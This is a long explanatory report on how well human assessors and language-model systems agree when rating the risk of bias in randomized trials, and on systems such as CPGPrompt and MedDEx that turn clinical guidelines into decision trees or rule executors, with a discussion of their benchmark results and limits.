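| Both say "low" | 40 | 75 |
| Both say "high" | 40 | 5 |
| They disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 74.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

In the second field, each assessor says "low" 85 times out of 100, so chance agreement is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.22. A program that printed "low" for every trial in ROBOTO2 would have a kappa of zero.

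A low kappa can mean that the assessors disagree a lot, or that nearly all the cases fall into one category. In *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database*, assessors using Cochrane's older tool agreed 66.7% of the time on each of two items, but the kappas were 0.45 and 0.31. Some researchers therefore use other coefficients. The prevalence-adjusted kappa depends only on the observed agreement (*Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, 2026), and would be 0.60 in both columns of the table. Another, Gwet's AC1, would be 0.60 in the first column and 0.73 in the second. The 100 pairs of ratings in the second column can thus score 0.22, 0.60 or 0.73, so comparisons between studies that use different coefficients mean little.

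### How often assessors agree on risk of bias

In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, 2020), four raters assessed one result from each of 70 trials. Kappa for the overall rating was 0.16. If the three possible ratings were equally common, two raters would agree on about 44% of trials, compared with 33% by chance. Agreement was best on the randomization process (kappa 0.45) and worst on deviations from the intended treatments (0.04 in trials assessed for the effect of being assigned to a treatment). Each assessment took 28 minutes on average, and the raters had trouble with the terminology, the wording of the questions and the medical subjects of the trials.

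More detailed instructions seem to help. A later study, *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, 2022), describes four raters working on a review of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. They first assessed five trials and got a kappa of −0.15. They then wrote instructions for answering each question for this disease and treatment, which took about 40 hours including the pilot. Kappa rose to 0.11 on the first five trials and reached 0.42 on the other eleven, while the time per trial fell from 168 minutes to 41. Practice probably accounts for some of this, and the eleven trials may have been easier. A team reviewing a different treatment would have to rewrite much of the document.

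People disagree on some questions more than others. *RoBuster* (Dhrangadhariya, 2026) reports how two experts answered RoB 2's questions for nine physiotherapy trials, with flowcharts to guide them. In the third domain, used in the back-pain example, they agreed in eight of the nine trials on whether nearly all the data were available. They agreed in three on whether the reason a value was missing *could* depend on the value itself, and in five on whether it *likely* did. They agreed in all nine on whether there was evidence that missing data had not biased the result, but only because the answer was "no information" every time. Nine trials are too few for precise figures, but the experts clearly agreed more on the factual questions than on those that asked them to imagine what might have happened.

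Even a factual question needs a threshold. For one trial, both experts picked out the same passage, which stated that 133 of 138 participants (96%) had been assessed at eight weeks. One expert answered that nearly all the data were available, and the other answered that they were not. The flowcharts now set the cut-off at 95%. This does little harm because a "no" to this question in RoB 2 only leads to the next question, but a cut-off would matter much more if it decided the final rating.

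The experts in Dhrangadhariya's data disagreed most often about whether the trial report contained an answer. In 83% of disagreements, one expert answered the question and the other recorded "no information". The same kind of disagreement had occurred with Cochrane's older tool. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* reported a kappa of 0.02 between the two groups' overall ratings of 108 trials, mainly because the Cochrane reviewers rated 45 trials "high" that the external reviewers rated "unclear".

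Many people also use RoB 2 in ways its developers did not intend. Moore, drawing on 19 months of editing for Cochrane, described ten common problems that persisted despite detailed guidance and webinars. Minozzi (2022) found that many reviews rated whole trials, although the tool assesses one result at a time.

### Simpler questions or better judgements

Wang, Keitz and colleagues (2025), in *Development of ROBUST-RCT*, blame such problems on RoB 2's complexity. They designed an alternative tool with six core items for review teams with less experienced members. Reviewers who used it in *Assessment of Bias in Clinical Trials with LLMs Using ROBUST-RCT* had a kappa of 0.49 before they discussed their differences. That is higher than most figures for RoB 2, but the confidence interval runs from 0.30 to 0.60. The kappa also measures agreement on individual items, which tends to be higher than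 agreement on RoB 2's overall rating.

*Assessing risk of bias in randomized trials* (Sterne, 2025) called ROBUST-RCT "a backwards step". Sterne, who helped develop RoB 2, argued that the new tool still requires complicated judgements and only leaves out the algorithm that connects them. To judge the effect of unblinding, for example, a reviewer must consider whether patients in the two groups expected different results, whether those expectations could affect the outcome, and whether patients sought other treatments on their own. ROBUST-RCT also lets each review team choose what percentage of missing data counts as a problem. Sterne replied that there is no meaningful way to set this percentage, because the risk of bias depends on why the data are missing.

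This dispute matters for AI because people who choose a procedure because it is easy to check may end up with one that assesses the wrong thing. Making a procedure less demanding is an easy way to raise agreement. For example, a rule that rates every trial with more than 10% missing data as "high risk" would produce almost perfect agreement between people, and a few lines of code could apply it. But it would give the wrong rating to a trial that lost 15% of its measurements at random because a machine broke.

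### What disagreement does to scores and checkers

Developers usually measure a model's accuracy by comparing its answers with an expert's. Suppose each question has two possible answers, one of which is better, and two experts each independently choose the better one with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². If they agree 80% of the time, q is about 0.89. A perfect system would match either expert only 89% of the time, and a system that was right 95% of the time would match an expert 85% of the time. A few dozen trials would be too few to tell these two systems apart.

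Combining experts raises this ceiling. A majority vote of three such experts would be right about 96% of the time if their errors were independent. If they share a misconception, their agreement will overstate their accuracy, and a better system will be marked wrong where it disagrees with them. Experts also make plain mistakes. In Dhrangadhariya's study, an expert had marked the wrong passage for one question, and the error was noticed only because GPT-3.5, a very old model, found the right one.

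There may be no better answer to a question such as whether missing data "likely" depended on their true values, in which case the expert labels record how one team interprets "likely". Chintalapati and colleagues' own annotators had a kappa of 0.40 on the signalling questions for 20 trials, and the paper attributes such disagreement partly to reviewers' different thresholds. A model that matches one team's labels perfectly has learned that team's thresholds, which another team might reject.

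Checkers have the same problem. The earlier calculation, in which a reviewer repairs 80% of a system's errors, assumes that the reviewer can recognize them. If a checker changes "probably yes" to "probably no" on a question where experts agree about half the time, the change may not be an improvement. The record still helps, because it shows that the dispute is about one judgement and not the number of missing patients. An organization can also settle its interpretation in advance, as the cannabis reviewers did, and then ask checkers to enforce it.

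### Whether reporting standards improve trials

Since so many disagreements concern missing information, fuller trial reports should make assessment easier. Hopewell and colleagues cite a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, which compared journals that endorse CONSORT with journals that don't. Trial reports in the endorsing journals covered 25 of 27 checklist items more completely. Hopewell and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove endorsement caused the difference. Journals that endorse CONSORT may also have stricter editors and attract better-funded research teams.

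It is less clear whether fuller reports mean better trials. *Bad Reporting Does Not Mean Bad Methods for Randomised Trials* (Soares, Daniels and colleagues, 2004) compared the protocols of an American radiotherapy group with its published papers. The investigators had properly concealed the allocation in every trial, but only about two fifths of the papers reported it. An assessor who took silence as a sign of bad methods would have misjudged most of these trials. *Evolution of Poor Reporting and Inadequate Methods over Time* (Dechartres, Trinquart and colleagues, 2017) found that across 20,920 trials, poor reporting had become less common, especially for randomization and concealment, while inadequate methods had declined less.

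CONSORT was meant only to improve how trials are reported, but even checking a report for completeness takes some judgement. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026), which used STROBE, the equivalent standard for observational studies, found that junior reviewers tended to accept authors' statements that they had met an item, while senior reviewers were stricter.

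### Steps that experts leave out

The cannabis reviewers needed 40 hours to write down things that RoB 2's guidance had not settled. Research on surgeons suggests why such gaps are common. In *cognitive task analysis*, an interviewer takes an expert through a task step by step and asks, for each decision, what the alternatives were and what the expert noticed that favoured one of them. Researchers can then compare the resulting list with what experts say without such prompting.

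In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked trauma surgeons how to insert a shunt (a temporary tube that carries blood past a damaged artery) in the thigh. Surgeons who described the operation from memory left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts*, Sullivan, Yates and colleagues (2014) studied three experts teaching an emergency operation to open the airway through the neck. On average, the experts omitted 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In later interviews, prompting raised the share of steps they described from 44% to 66%.

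These studies are small, and the airway operation had only five decision steps. The lists that defined a complete description also came from the same kind of interview that the researchers were testing. The pattern is still bad for AI. Experts left out more of the decisions, which a system needs when a case is unusual, than of the actions, which an observer could see anyway.

Professional bodies consult many experts when they write standards, rather than relying on one surgeon's memory. For CONSORT 2025, Hopewell and colleagues reviewed the literature, surveyed 317 people in the first of three rounds, and held a two-day meeting of 30 experts. This process should catch what one expert forgets and another remembers, but it is less likely to catch what everyone in the field does automatically.

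Watching beginners use a draft is a good way to find those gaps. Wang and colleagues asked each of 15 junior reviewers to think aloud while assessing a difficult trial with the draft of ROBUST-RCT and its manual. Four of the first five made mistakes on the item about whether the investigators had analysed participants in their originally assigned groups. The developers removed that item from the core set and changed another to cover part of the same problem. The remaining testers then assessed the core items correctly. A developer could test a procedure on a language model in the same way, though a model's output is less likely than a beginner's comments to reveal confusion.

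### Patients with several conditions

A procedure can be complete for the case its writers had in mind and still fail when combined with another. In *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients with Multiple Comorbid Diseases*, Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005) imagined a 79-year-old woman with osteoporosis, osteoarthritis, type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic lung disease, and applied the guideline for each condition. She would have to take 12 medicines, costing $406 a month, and follow a complicated programme of diet, exercise and monitoring. Some of the treatments could interact badly with each other or with her other diseases. Most of the guidelines Boyd and colleagues examined did not cover how to adapt their advice for such patients.

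In *Drug-Disease and Drug-Drug Interactions* (2015), Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues counted the possible conflicts in 12 NICE guidelines. The drugs recommended for type 2 diabetes had 133 potentially serious interactions with drugs recommended for 11 other common conditions. They also had 32 potentially serious interactions with the conditions themselves, 27 of which involved chronic kidney disease. The guidelines mentioned few of these interactions. An AI system could therefore follow each guideline exactly and still write a dangerous prescription, and a person who checked its step records one guideline at a time would find no errors.

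Software can look up known drug interactions, but deciding which of 12 useful medicines a frail patient should go without is much harder. NICE's 2016 guideline on multimorbidity (having several long-term conditions) recommends that clinicians weigh the benefits and burdens of treatments together, taking account of what matters to the patient. This is sensible advice, but it leaves the hardest decision to the clinician's judgement, so a checker has little to test.

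Regularly reviewing all of a patient's conditions together may not improve patients' lives. *Management of Multimorbidity Using a Patient-Centred Care Model* (Salisbury, Man and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomized trial of such reviews in 33 British general practices with 1,546 patients. Patients in the practices that offered the reviews were more satisfied with their care, but their quality of life was no better than that of the other patients.

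## Translating clinical guidelines into executable rules

A programmer who turns a guideline into code has to decide in advance every point that the text leaves to trained readers. Software developers have attempted this since the early 1980s. Language models can now draft the rules, read a patient's record and write the treatment plan. Recent experiments test whether the models should also apply the rules or leave that to a rule executor.

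### Guideline languages before language models

A *computer-interpretable guideline* expresses a clinical guideline's knowledge in a form that a computer can use to advise clinicians. Researchers designed languages for writing these guidelines, and *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* describes the two main designs. Arden Syntax represents each medical decision as a separate module that specifies the situation in which a rule may apply, the conditions that trigger it and the resulting action. PROforma and similar languages, including Asbru and GLIF, represent networks of decisions and actions that take place in sequence or in parallel.

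Working out what a guideline meant was harder than choosing a language to express it in. *What Role Can Process Mining Play in Recurrent Clinical Guidelines Issues?* cites a well-known 2003 comparison, which found that all the languages it covered could represent a guideline as a plan of actions over time. In the early 2000s, researchers in the European project Protocure translated two medical protocols, for jaundice in newborns and for type 2 diabetes, into the guideline language Asbru and then into formal logic. They tried to prove that the protocols had desirable properties, as engineers do for safety-critical software. The attempt exposed ambiguities and missing information, which a panel of medical experts judged to be serious problems.

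People also encoded the same text differently. In a 1998 experiment by Vimla Patel and colleagues, physicians and computer scientists translated a guideline on encephalopathy, a brain disorder, into GLIF. The physicians added medical knowledge that wasn't in the text, while the computer scientists stayed closer to the wording. When the two groups worked together, their versions became consistent. The translation method can matter too. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review of this field, reports that rules produced with GEM, a system for marking up guideline text, covered more clinical situations than rules written by hand.

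### Walking a model through a decision tree

*CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) uses language models both to translate guidelines and to apply them. The guidelines cover headache, lower back pain and suspected prostate cancer. A model converts each one into a decision tree, working through long texts in pieces and merging the results. Some nodes check a single finding, such as a thunderclap headache, which becomes extremely painful within seconds. Others check several findings at once; the migraine node, for example, requires at least two of three listed features.

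A program then walks through the tree for each patient. At every node, it prompts the model with yes-or-no questions about the patient's notes, counts the answers if the node requires a minimum number, and follows the matching branch. It logs each question, answer and branch as a step record.

The first drafts of the trees contained errors, which Deng and colleagues fixed by changing the prompt or editing the result. The model sometimes miscounted how many criteria a node required, or grouped related criteria too loosely. It was also less precise with time limits, such as a requirement that symptoms last more than a certain number of weeks.

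Another model wrote 323 invented patient notes from the finished trees to test the system. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, then answered the questions in five separate runs. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the system's positive answers that were right with the share of actual positives that it found. A perfect score is 1. For comparison, the third row gives the calculated score of a program that refers every patient without reading the notes.

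| | Headache | Lower back pain | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that call for referral | 98 of 128 | 99 of 99 | 91 of 96 |
| CPGPrompt: refer or not | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Refer everyone | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| CPGPrompt: choose the right action | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Same, notes with one clear finding | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Same, notes with several findings | 0.41 | 0.73 | No such notes |
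| Same, notes that rule out a similar condition | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Same, notes with nothing that needs action | 0.06 | No such notes | 1.00 |

CPGPrompt never missed a patient who needed a referral, which Deng and colleagues consider an important safety feature, but a system that referred everyone would have achieved the same result. CPGPrompt wrongly referred about 70% of the headache patients who didn't need a referral, and every patient in the back-pain test needed one.

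Choosing among the guideline's actions was a harder test, and the results depended on the kind of information the guideline used. The prostate guideline relies on laboratory values, such as whether the prostate-specific antigen level is at least 20 micrograms per litre. The headache guideline relies on symptoms that patients describe, and the model often failed to treat phrases like "denies neurological deficits" as a clear "no". In the back-pain guideline, it had trouble telling a first episode within 12 weeks from pain that had not improved after one to six weeks. The trees check urgent conditions first, so a model biased towards "yes" stops early and refers the patient. The human assessors who used RoB 2 also agreed more on numbers than on judgements.

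The test could not reveal mistakes in the trees themselves, because the invented notes came from those trees. A wrong branch would produce a matching patient and a wrong answer treated as correct.

### Leaving the choice of pathway to code

CPGPrompt queries the model at every node. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes MedDEx, which uses the model only at the beginning and the end. The model first reads the patient's record and fills in a fixed list of facts. A rule executor then computes what follows from those facts and selects the pathway. Finally, the model writes a plan from the guideline text for that pathway.

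Lu and colleagues represent each guideline as a "rule pack" with three parts: a list of the conditions that the guideline depends on; rules for deriving further facts, such as the stage of a cancer; and a graph of decisions. The model extracts some facts directly from a patient record and collects raw evidence for the facts that the rules must derive. Together these give the full patient state. The rule executor then returns the options that the guideline permits, and the model writes its answer using only the guideline text for those options.

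The example is a patient whose surgeons have removed a 1.8 cm lung tumour. One of two lymph nodes from the root of the lung contained cancer, and the tumour has an EGFR gene mutation that certain drugs can target. Doctors describe the cancer's stage with three categories: T for the tumour's size and local spread, N for affected lymph nodes, and M for distant spread.

| Formula | Model or code | In this case |
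|---|---|---|
| (ŝ, e) = M(READ, x, P) | Model | Surgery complete; EGFR mutation; 1.8 cm; one positive lymph node |
| s = ŝ ∪ F(e) | Code | Stage T1b N1 M0 |
| O = R(s) | Code | No distant spread and surgery complete, so treatment after surgery |
| y = M(WRITE, x, s, G_O) | Model | The drug osimertinib for at least three years |

The patient's clinician had recorded the same stage and treatment. Two other systems did worse on this case. MedAgents, in which several copies of a model play specialists and discuss the patient, never settled on a treatment setting and suggested chemotherapy or any drug that targets EGFR. LCAgent, an earlier system that also chooses the pathway by rules, missed the positive lymph node but still recommended osimertinib, so a checker who saw only its choice of drug would not have caught the error.

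The published rules also show which reading errors would have mattered. If the model had recorded that surgery was not complete, the executor would have classified the tumour as removable, and the plan would have been for an operation the patient had already had. If the model had missed the positive lymph node, the stage would have been wrong, but the patient would have stayed on the right pathway because the rules don't use lymph node status once surgery is complete.

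When Lu and colleagues had the model assign the stage instead of using code to do it, the share of completely correct stages fell by 18.8 percentage points. Agreement with the reference treatment plans fell by only 1.3 points, probably because many staging errors didn't change the pathway.

### Comparisons with the same guideline knowledge

Lu and colleagues compared MedDEx with other systems on three benchmarks. In each comparison, every system used the same underlying model and had access to the same guideline knowledge.

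*MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 7,747 multiple-choice questions based on decision trees from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an American alliance of cancer centres. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents MEGA-CDP, for which GPT-5.2 converted 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines into trees and invented a patient for each route through them. Systems must give both the route and the conclusion for 7,458 test cases. *Benchmarking Multimodal Real-World Clinical Reasoning for Precision Lung Cancer Diagnosis and Treatment* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents LungCURE, which uses the records of 1,000 real patients in China.

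These are some of the results with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. MA-RAG is a system that searches for more evidence when its candidate answers disagree.

| System | MedGUIDE: right answers | MedGUIDE: model calls per case | MEGA-CDP: agreement on conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.8% | 1.0 | 83.2% |
| MedAgents | 69.4% | 20.7 | 77.2% |
| MA-RAG | 69.3% | 1.1 | 83.7% |
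| MedDEx | 69.7% | 2.0 | 96.3% |

The MEGA-CDP percentages are average grades from a judge model, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, so a score of 83.2% does not necessarily mean that a model was right in 83.2% of cases. Chen and colleagues reported an accuracy of 60.9% for Qwen3-8B when it was given the guideline text. MedDEx's improvement is still large, but the similarity between its route and the reference route rose much less, from 77.6% to 80.7%.

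However, this benchmark favours a rule executor, because Lu and colleagues built MedDEx's rules directly from the trees that GPT-5.2 had used to invent the patients. GPT-5.2 also wrote each note to contain the patient's facts, so if the model extracts them, the code can follow the original path through the tree. The 96.3% therefore shows that the model usually extracts the facts correctly and that code follows a tree more reliably than a small model does. It doesn't show that the trees match the guidelines. Chen and colleagues checked that separately on a sample from 500 guidelines, using both a model and human reviewers, and found problems in fewer than 0.5% of the paths.

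On MedGUIDE, MedDEx led the best rival by less than half a point. One reason is that its rules may permit several options, and the model still has to choose among them. Some questions also seem answerable without the tree. In the sample question Li and colleagues printed, the patient description includes "the plan is to initiate arsenic trioxide", and the correct option is treatment with arsenic trioxide. They also excluded trees with loops or ambiguous endpoints, so the benchmark leaves out guidelines that would be especially hard to turn into rules.

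The difference in computation on MedGUIDE was much clearer. MedDEx took 1.1 seconds per case, compared with 152.3 for MedAgents, which made ten times as many calls. But a single model scored less than one point below MedDEx with one call instead of two. These results are a good reason to avoid long discussions between copies of a model, but a weaker reason to add a rule executor for simple multiple-choice questions.

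LungCURE is the most realistic test because the patients are real. Lu and colleagues ran it with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, in Chinese and in English. MedDEx assigned the stage most accurately in all six combinations of model and language, but it got all three categories right in only 18% to 32% of cases, compared with 7% to 22% for the best competing method in each combination.

MedDEx's treatment plans also agreed best with the reference plans in five of the six combinations; LCAgent did better with Qwen3-8B in Chinese. Lu and colleagues describe the reference plans as the treating clinicians' own decisions, but Hao and colleagues, who built the benchmark, say senior clinicians wrote them from structured facts while strictly following NCCN and Chinese guidelines. If Hao and colleagues are right, agreement with these plans mostly measures adherence to the guidelines rather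 than what doctors would do with a difficult patient.

Lu and colleagues also tested pathway choice separately. They gave a model and the rule executor the same patient facts and the correct stage, and each had to choose one of nine lung-cancer scenarios.

| Who chose the scenario | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|
| Model with a list of the scenarios | 38.3% |
| Model with the guideline's entry rules, word for word | 59.5% |
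| Same, with step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% |
| Same, with reasoning and nine worked examples | 35.4% |
| Rule executor | 79.9% |

Even when given the exact rules, the model applied them less reliably than code did. The difference was greatest for metastatic cancer, where the best prompt reached 52.1% and the executor 86.8%. The rules for those patients check for a treatable mutation, earlier treatment and the number of tumours in a fixed order. For other patients, the executor led by only about four percentage points. The executor disagreed with the reference scenarios in 20% of cases, but these disagreements are hard to interpret because a keyword program inferred the scenarios from the written plans. Some may be errors in that program, and others may be cases in which the plan departed from the rules.

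A further experiment suggests that much of the benefit comes from limiting what the model reads. When Lu and colleagues gave the model all nine scenario guidelines at the writing stage instead of only the relevant one, agreement with the reference plans fell from 65.5% to 49.8%. When the model, rather than the code, chose the relevant guideline, agreement fell by only 4.7 points.

### Whether larger models need the rules

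All three models that Lu and colleagues tested are small by current standards. The strongest models in the study, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, helped write the rules but weren't tested. A model that can turn a guideline into correct code may also be able to apply the guideline reliably. If so, a rule executor would still be cheaper and easier to check, but might not be more accurate.

Results from larger models in early 2026 suggest that size alone didn't solve the problem. In Chen and colleagues' tests, with the guideline in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right conclusion in 75.4% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 63.1%, barely more than Qwen3-8B. To score the routes, a judge model grades how well each step matches a reference step, from 0 to 1. A program then lines up the two sequences in order and computes

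cost = (1/K) Σ (1 − cₖ),

where K is the number of matched pairs and cₖ is the grade of pair k. A lower cost means that the model kept closer to the guideline's route. GPT-5.4 had the lowest cost of the 16 models, at 28%, compared with 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 48% for Qwen3-8B. So GPT-5.4 followed the guidelines' steps more closely than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but reached the right conclusion less often.

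Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested nine models, most released between December 2025 and April 2026, on 1,586 decisions from NCCN guidelines. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 37.2% right under a strict scoring program, and all nine failed on the same 35.7% of decisions. The failures were concentrated in decisions where the model had to choose between pathways before working within one. MedDEx uses code to make this choice. In 3% to 9% of decisions, a model's reasoning contained the correct next step but the model didn't commit to it in its final answer, a mistake a rule executor can't make.

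On LungCURE, a larger model helped more than MedDEx's rules did. On a subset of the benchmark, Hao and colleagues found that Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, got the full stage right in about 60% of cases when it read images of the records. That is roughly twice what MedDEx achieved with Qwen3-8B, though on different cases. Larger models still improved with LCAgent, which has separate agents assess T, N and M and then combines their answers by rule. Qwen3.5 rose to between 66% and 69%, and GPT-5.2 rose from about 36% to between 48% and 50%. With LCAgent, Qwen3.5's treatment recommendations also matched the reference plans more closely, but in English its written reasoning became much less similar to the clinicians' reasoning.

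None of this shows whether the newest models would benefit from MedDEx. A fair test would run them on the same facts and guideline, with and without the executor.

### Who checks the translation

Software that executes a guideline applies a wrong rule to every patient who meets the rule's conditions. If a programmer enters the wrong threshold for tumour size, the software will mis-stage every patient whose tumour falls between the wrong value and the right one. Running it again won't expose the mistake, because the answer will be the same each time, but a single correction fixes it for every patient.

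Lu and colleagues checked the two models' draft code against the original guidelines, ran tests based on examples in the guidelines, and reviewed the code themselves. They acknowledge that this was not independent clinical validation. In CPGPrompt, the research team checked the trees, and three outside clinicians reviewed ten of the invented notes for each condition. An earlier paper, *Towards computerizing intensive care sedation guidelines*, warned that translating guidelines without a domain expert is more likely to introduce errors.

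A clinician should examine how MedDEx's lung-cancer rules handle patients who haven't been tested for a "driver" mutation, such as the EGFR mutation in the case above. Patients with metastatic cancer and a driver mutation go to one group of scenarios, and most other metastatic patients go to the scenarios for cancers without one. As published, the rules for the second group don't require a negative test result, so an untested patient could end up there too. An oncologist would want to know whether the patient had been tested, but a programmer might accept the rule as a sensible default. MedDEx can record the mutation status as unknown and pass this to the model that writes the plan, which may then recommend a test. Lu and colleagues didn't test a version that stops when such a fact is missing.

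A translated guideline therefore needs more than a check that its code runs correctly. *From correct arithmetic to clinical safety*, a developer's article about medical calculators for children, calls for three separate checks before clinical use: formal verification of the code, independent clinical review of how faithfully it follows the guideline, and tests with the people who will use it. Guideline writers could also make the translation easier. *Development of computable guidelines* proposes a checklist for involving health informatics specialists in the writing and encouraging structured wording. Developers of business procedures have similarly tried rewriting instructions with fixed keywords. But each rule pack covers one guideline, so even a perfect translation leaves conflicts between guidelines unresolved.

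### Errors in the facts

Reviewers can check the rules once, but each patient brings new facts, and errors in those facts add up quickly. In MedDEx's English results with Qwen2.5-7B, the second-weakest model at staging in Chinese, the system got T right in 52% of cases, N in 71% and M in 67%. It got all three right in 27% of cases, close to the 25% expected if the errors were independent. If the staging code is correct, most of these errors must come from what the model read in the record, though some may reflect mistakes in the reference stages.

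The inputs to staging rules are hard to extract from medical records. Hao and colleagues give the example of "bilateral hilar and mediastinal nodes", which covers several groups of lymph nodes on both sides of the chest. The N category depends on whether an affected node is on the same side as the tumour, so the system has to split the phrase into separate sites and compare each with the tumour's position. If it gets one side wrong, the code will compute the wrong stage with no sign of the error.

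The format of the facts also matters. Lu and colleagues kept the rule executor unchanged and gradually made its inputs worse. The executor chose the reference scenario in 67.0% of cases when it had the full set of structured facts and computed stages, and in 24.7% when it had a free-text description of the patient and a stage that the model had guessed. A person with the pathology report can also check a structured entry such as "1.8 cm" in seconds.

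Extra model calls may help more with reading records than with choosing pathways. In *Deep reflective reasoning in interdependence constrained structured data extraction from clinical notes* (2026), the open model Llama 3.3 repeatedly reviewed the facts it had extracted about lung-cancer patients. After 15 rounds, the share of patients assigned the correct overall stage had risen from 68% to 83%, which left about one in six with the wrong stage.

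Sometimes the record lacks necessary facts, and somebody has to ask for them. Chen and colleagues tested how well models do this by hiding the patient description and letting the models ask a simulated patient one yes-or-no question at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 45.4%, even though it completed the conversation in 99% of cases and had access to the guideline throughout.

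## Experiments in systematic reviews of medical trials

Written rules cover each stage of a systematic review, from searching for trials to pooling results, and Cochrane publishes many of its reviewers' ratings. Researchers can therefore compare a model with experts at several stages. Most of these experiments use RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for assessing the risk of bias in randomized trials. In the earliest experiment, the developers invented their own steps.

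### Finding the step that fails

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought improved the programs behind Elicit. A developer starts with the simplest possible division of a task, runs it on papers with known answers, and looks at the wrong results. A visualizer called ICE shows the input and output of every call to the model, so the developer can find the step where an error began. The developer then splits that step into smaller ones, gives the model more of the paper, or rewrites the instructions, and runs the program again. The paper's scores are out of date because they come from text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, but the method would work with any model.

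One task was to decide whether a trial used a placebo and, if so, to describe it. Elicit's existing program ranked the paper's paragraphs by relevance and asked the model to answer from the top one. It classified 71% of 48 test trials correctly. All 14 trials it got wrong did use a placebo, and each time the ranking step had missed the clearest mention of it. The model's answer was usually reasonable given the paragraph it received.

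Reppert and colleagues replaced this program with two lines of reasoning that imitated their own. In one, the model listed the trial's arms (the groups that receive different treatments), looked for one that seemed to be a placebo, and assessed whether participants could have told which arm they were in. In the other, the model read every paragraph separately for evidence of a placebo, and the program combined the answers. Accuracy rose to 98%. On 20 trials where the model also had to describe the placebo, accuracy rose from 25% to 65%, because the model was given several relevant paragraphs at once.

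The execution records showed that nearly all of the improvement in classification came from reading every paragraph. The other line of reasoning was the part of the program that most resembled expert reasoning, but it contributed almost nothing. Whenever it found a likely placebo arm, it also found that participants might have recognized their treatment, so it concluded that the answer was unclear.

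A much simpler program classified nearly as many trials correctly, with 45 of the 48 (94%) compared with 47 for the full decomposition. It answered "placebo" if the paper contained words like "placebo" and none like "open-label", and "no placebo" otherwise. It was much worse at describing the placebo, at 10%. A developer who wants to know whether a set of steps is worth using therefore needs to compare it with a simple alternative as well as with the old version of the program.

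Another task was to report how well the participants in each trial arm kept to their treatment. Better selection of paragraphs raised accuracy on 135 arms from 53% to 61%, and adding examples of good answers written by experts raised it to 70%. Accuracy fell from 61% to 54% when the program took the plausible extra step of discarding irrelevant paragraphs in a second pass, or of adding missing context to each one. The papers gave information on adherence for only 56 of the 135 arms, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored about 59%, which is higher than Ought's initial 53%.

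### How well models rate the risk of bias

Later researchers tested models on RoB 2 itself. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) used trials that Cochrane had already rated, and three reviewers rated them again. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) also used two sets of human ratings. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with ratings from meta-analyses in leading journals. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) included RoB 2's decision trees in the prompt as rules. All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier.

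| Study | Models | Trials | Human ratings | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chintalapati and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 | 245 | The team's experts | Answers to the questions; code computes ratings |
| Huang, Lai and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40 | Cochrane reviewers; a new panel | Answers and ratings |
| Gandhi and colleagues | ChatGPT o3 | 50 | Original reviewers; a new panel | Ratings, with the questions and branches in the prompt |
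| Nyrhi and colleagues | ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Grok 3, Gemini Flash 2.0 | 100 | Original reviewers | Ratings |
| Lai and colleagues | o3-mini-high | 29 | Cochrane reviewers | Answers and ratings, with the decision rules in the prompt |

The next table gives agreement by domain for three of these studies. Lai and colleagues counted only whether a rating was "low", so their percentages should be higher than percentages based on three categories. The figures from Gandhi and colleagues are weighted kappas, which give more weight to a disagreement between "low" and "high" than to one between neighbouring ratings.

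| Domain | Huang, Lai and colleagues: model and panel | Lai and colleagues: model and Cochrane | Gandhi and colleagues: model and panel | Same study: original reviewers and panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization | 85% | 62% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Deviations from treatment | 65% or 55% | 76% | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Missing data | 84% | 78% | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Measurement | 76% | 88% | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Selective reporting | 94% | 69% | 0.37 | 0.22 |
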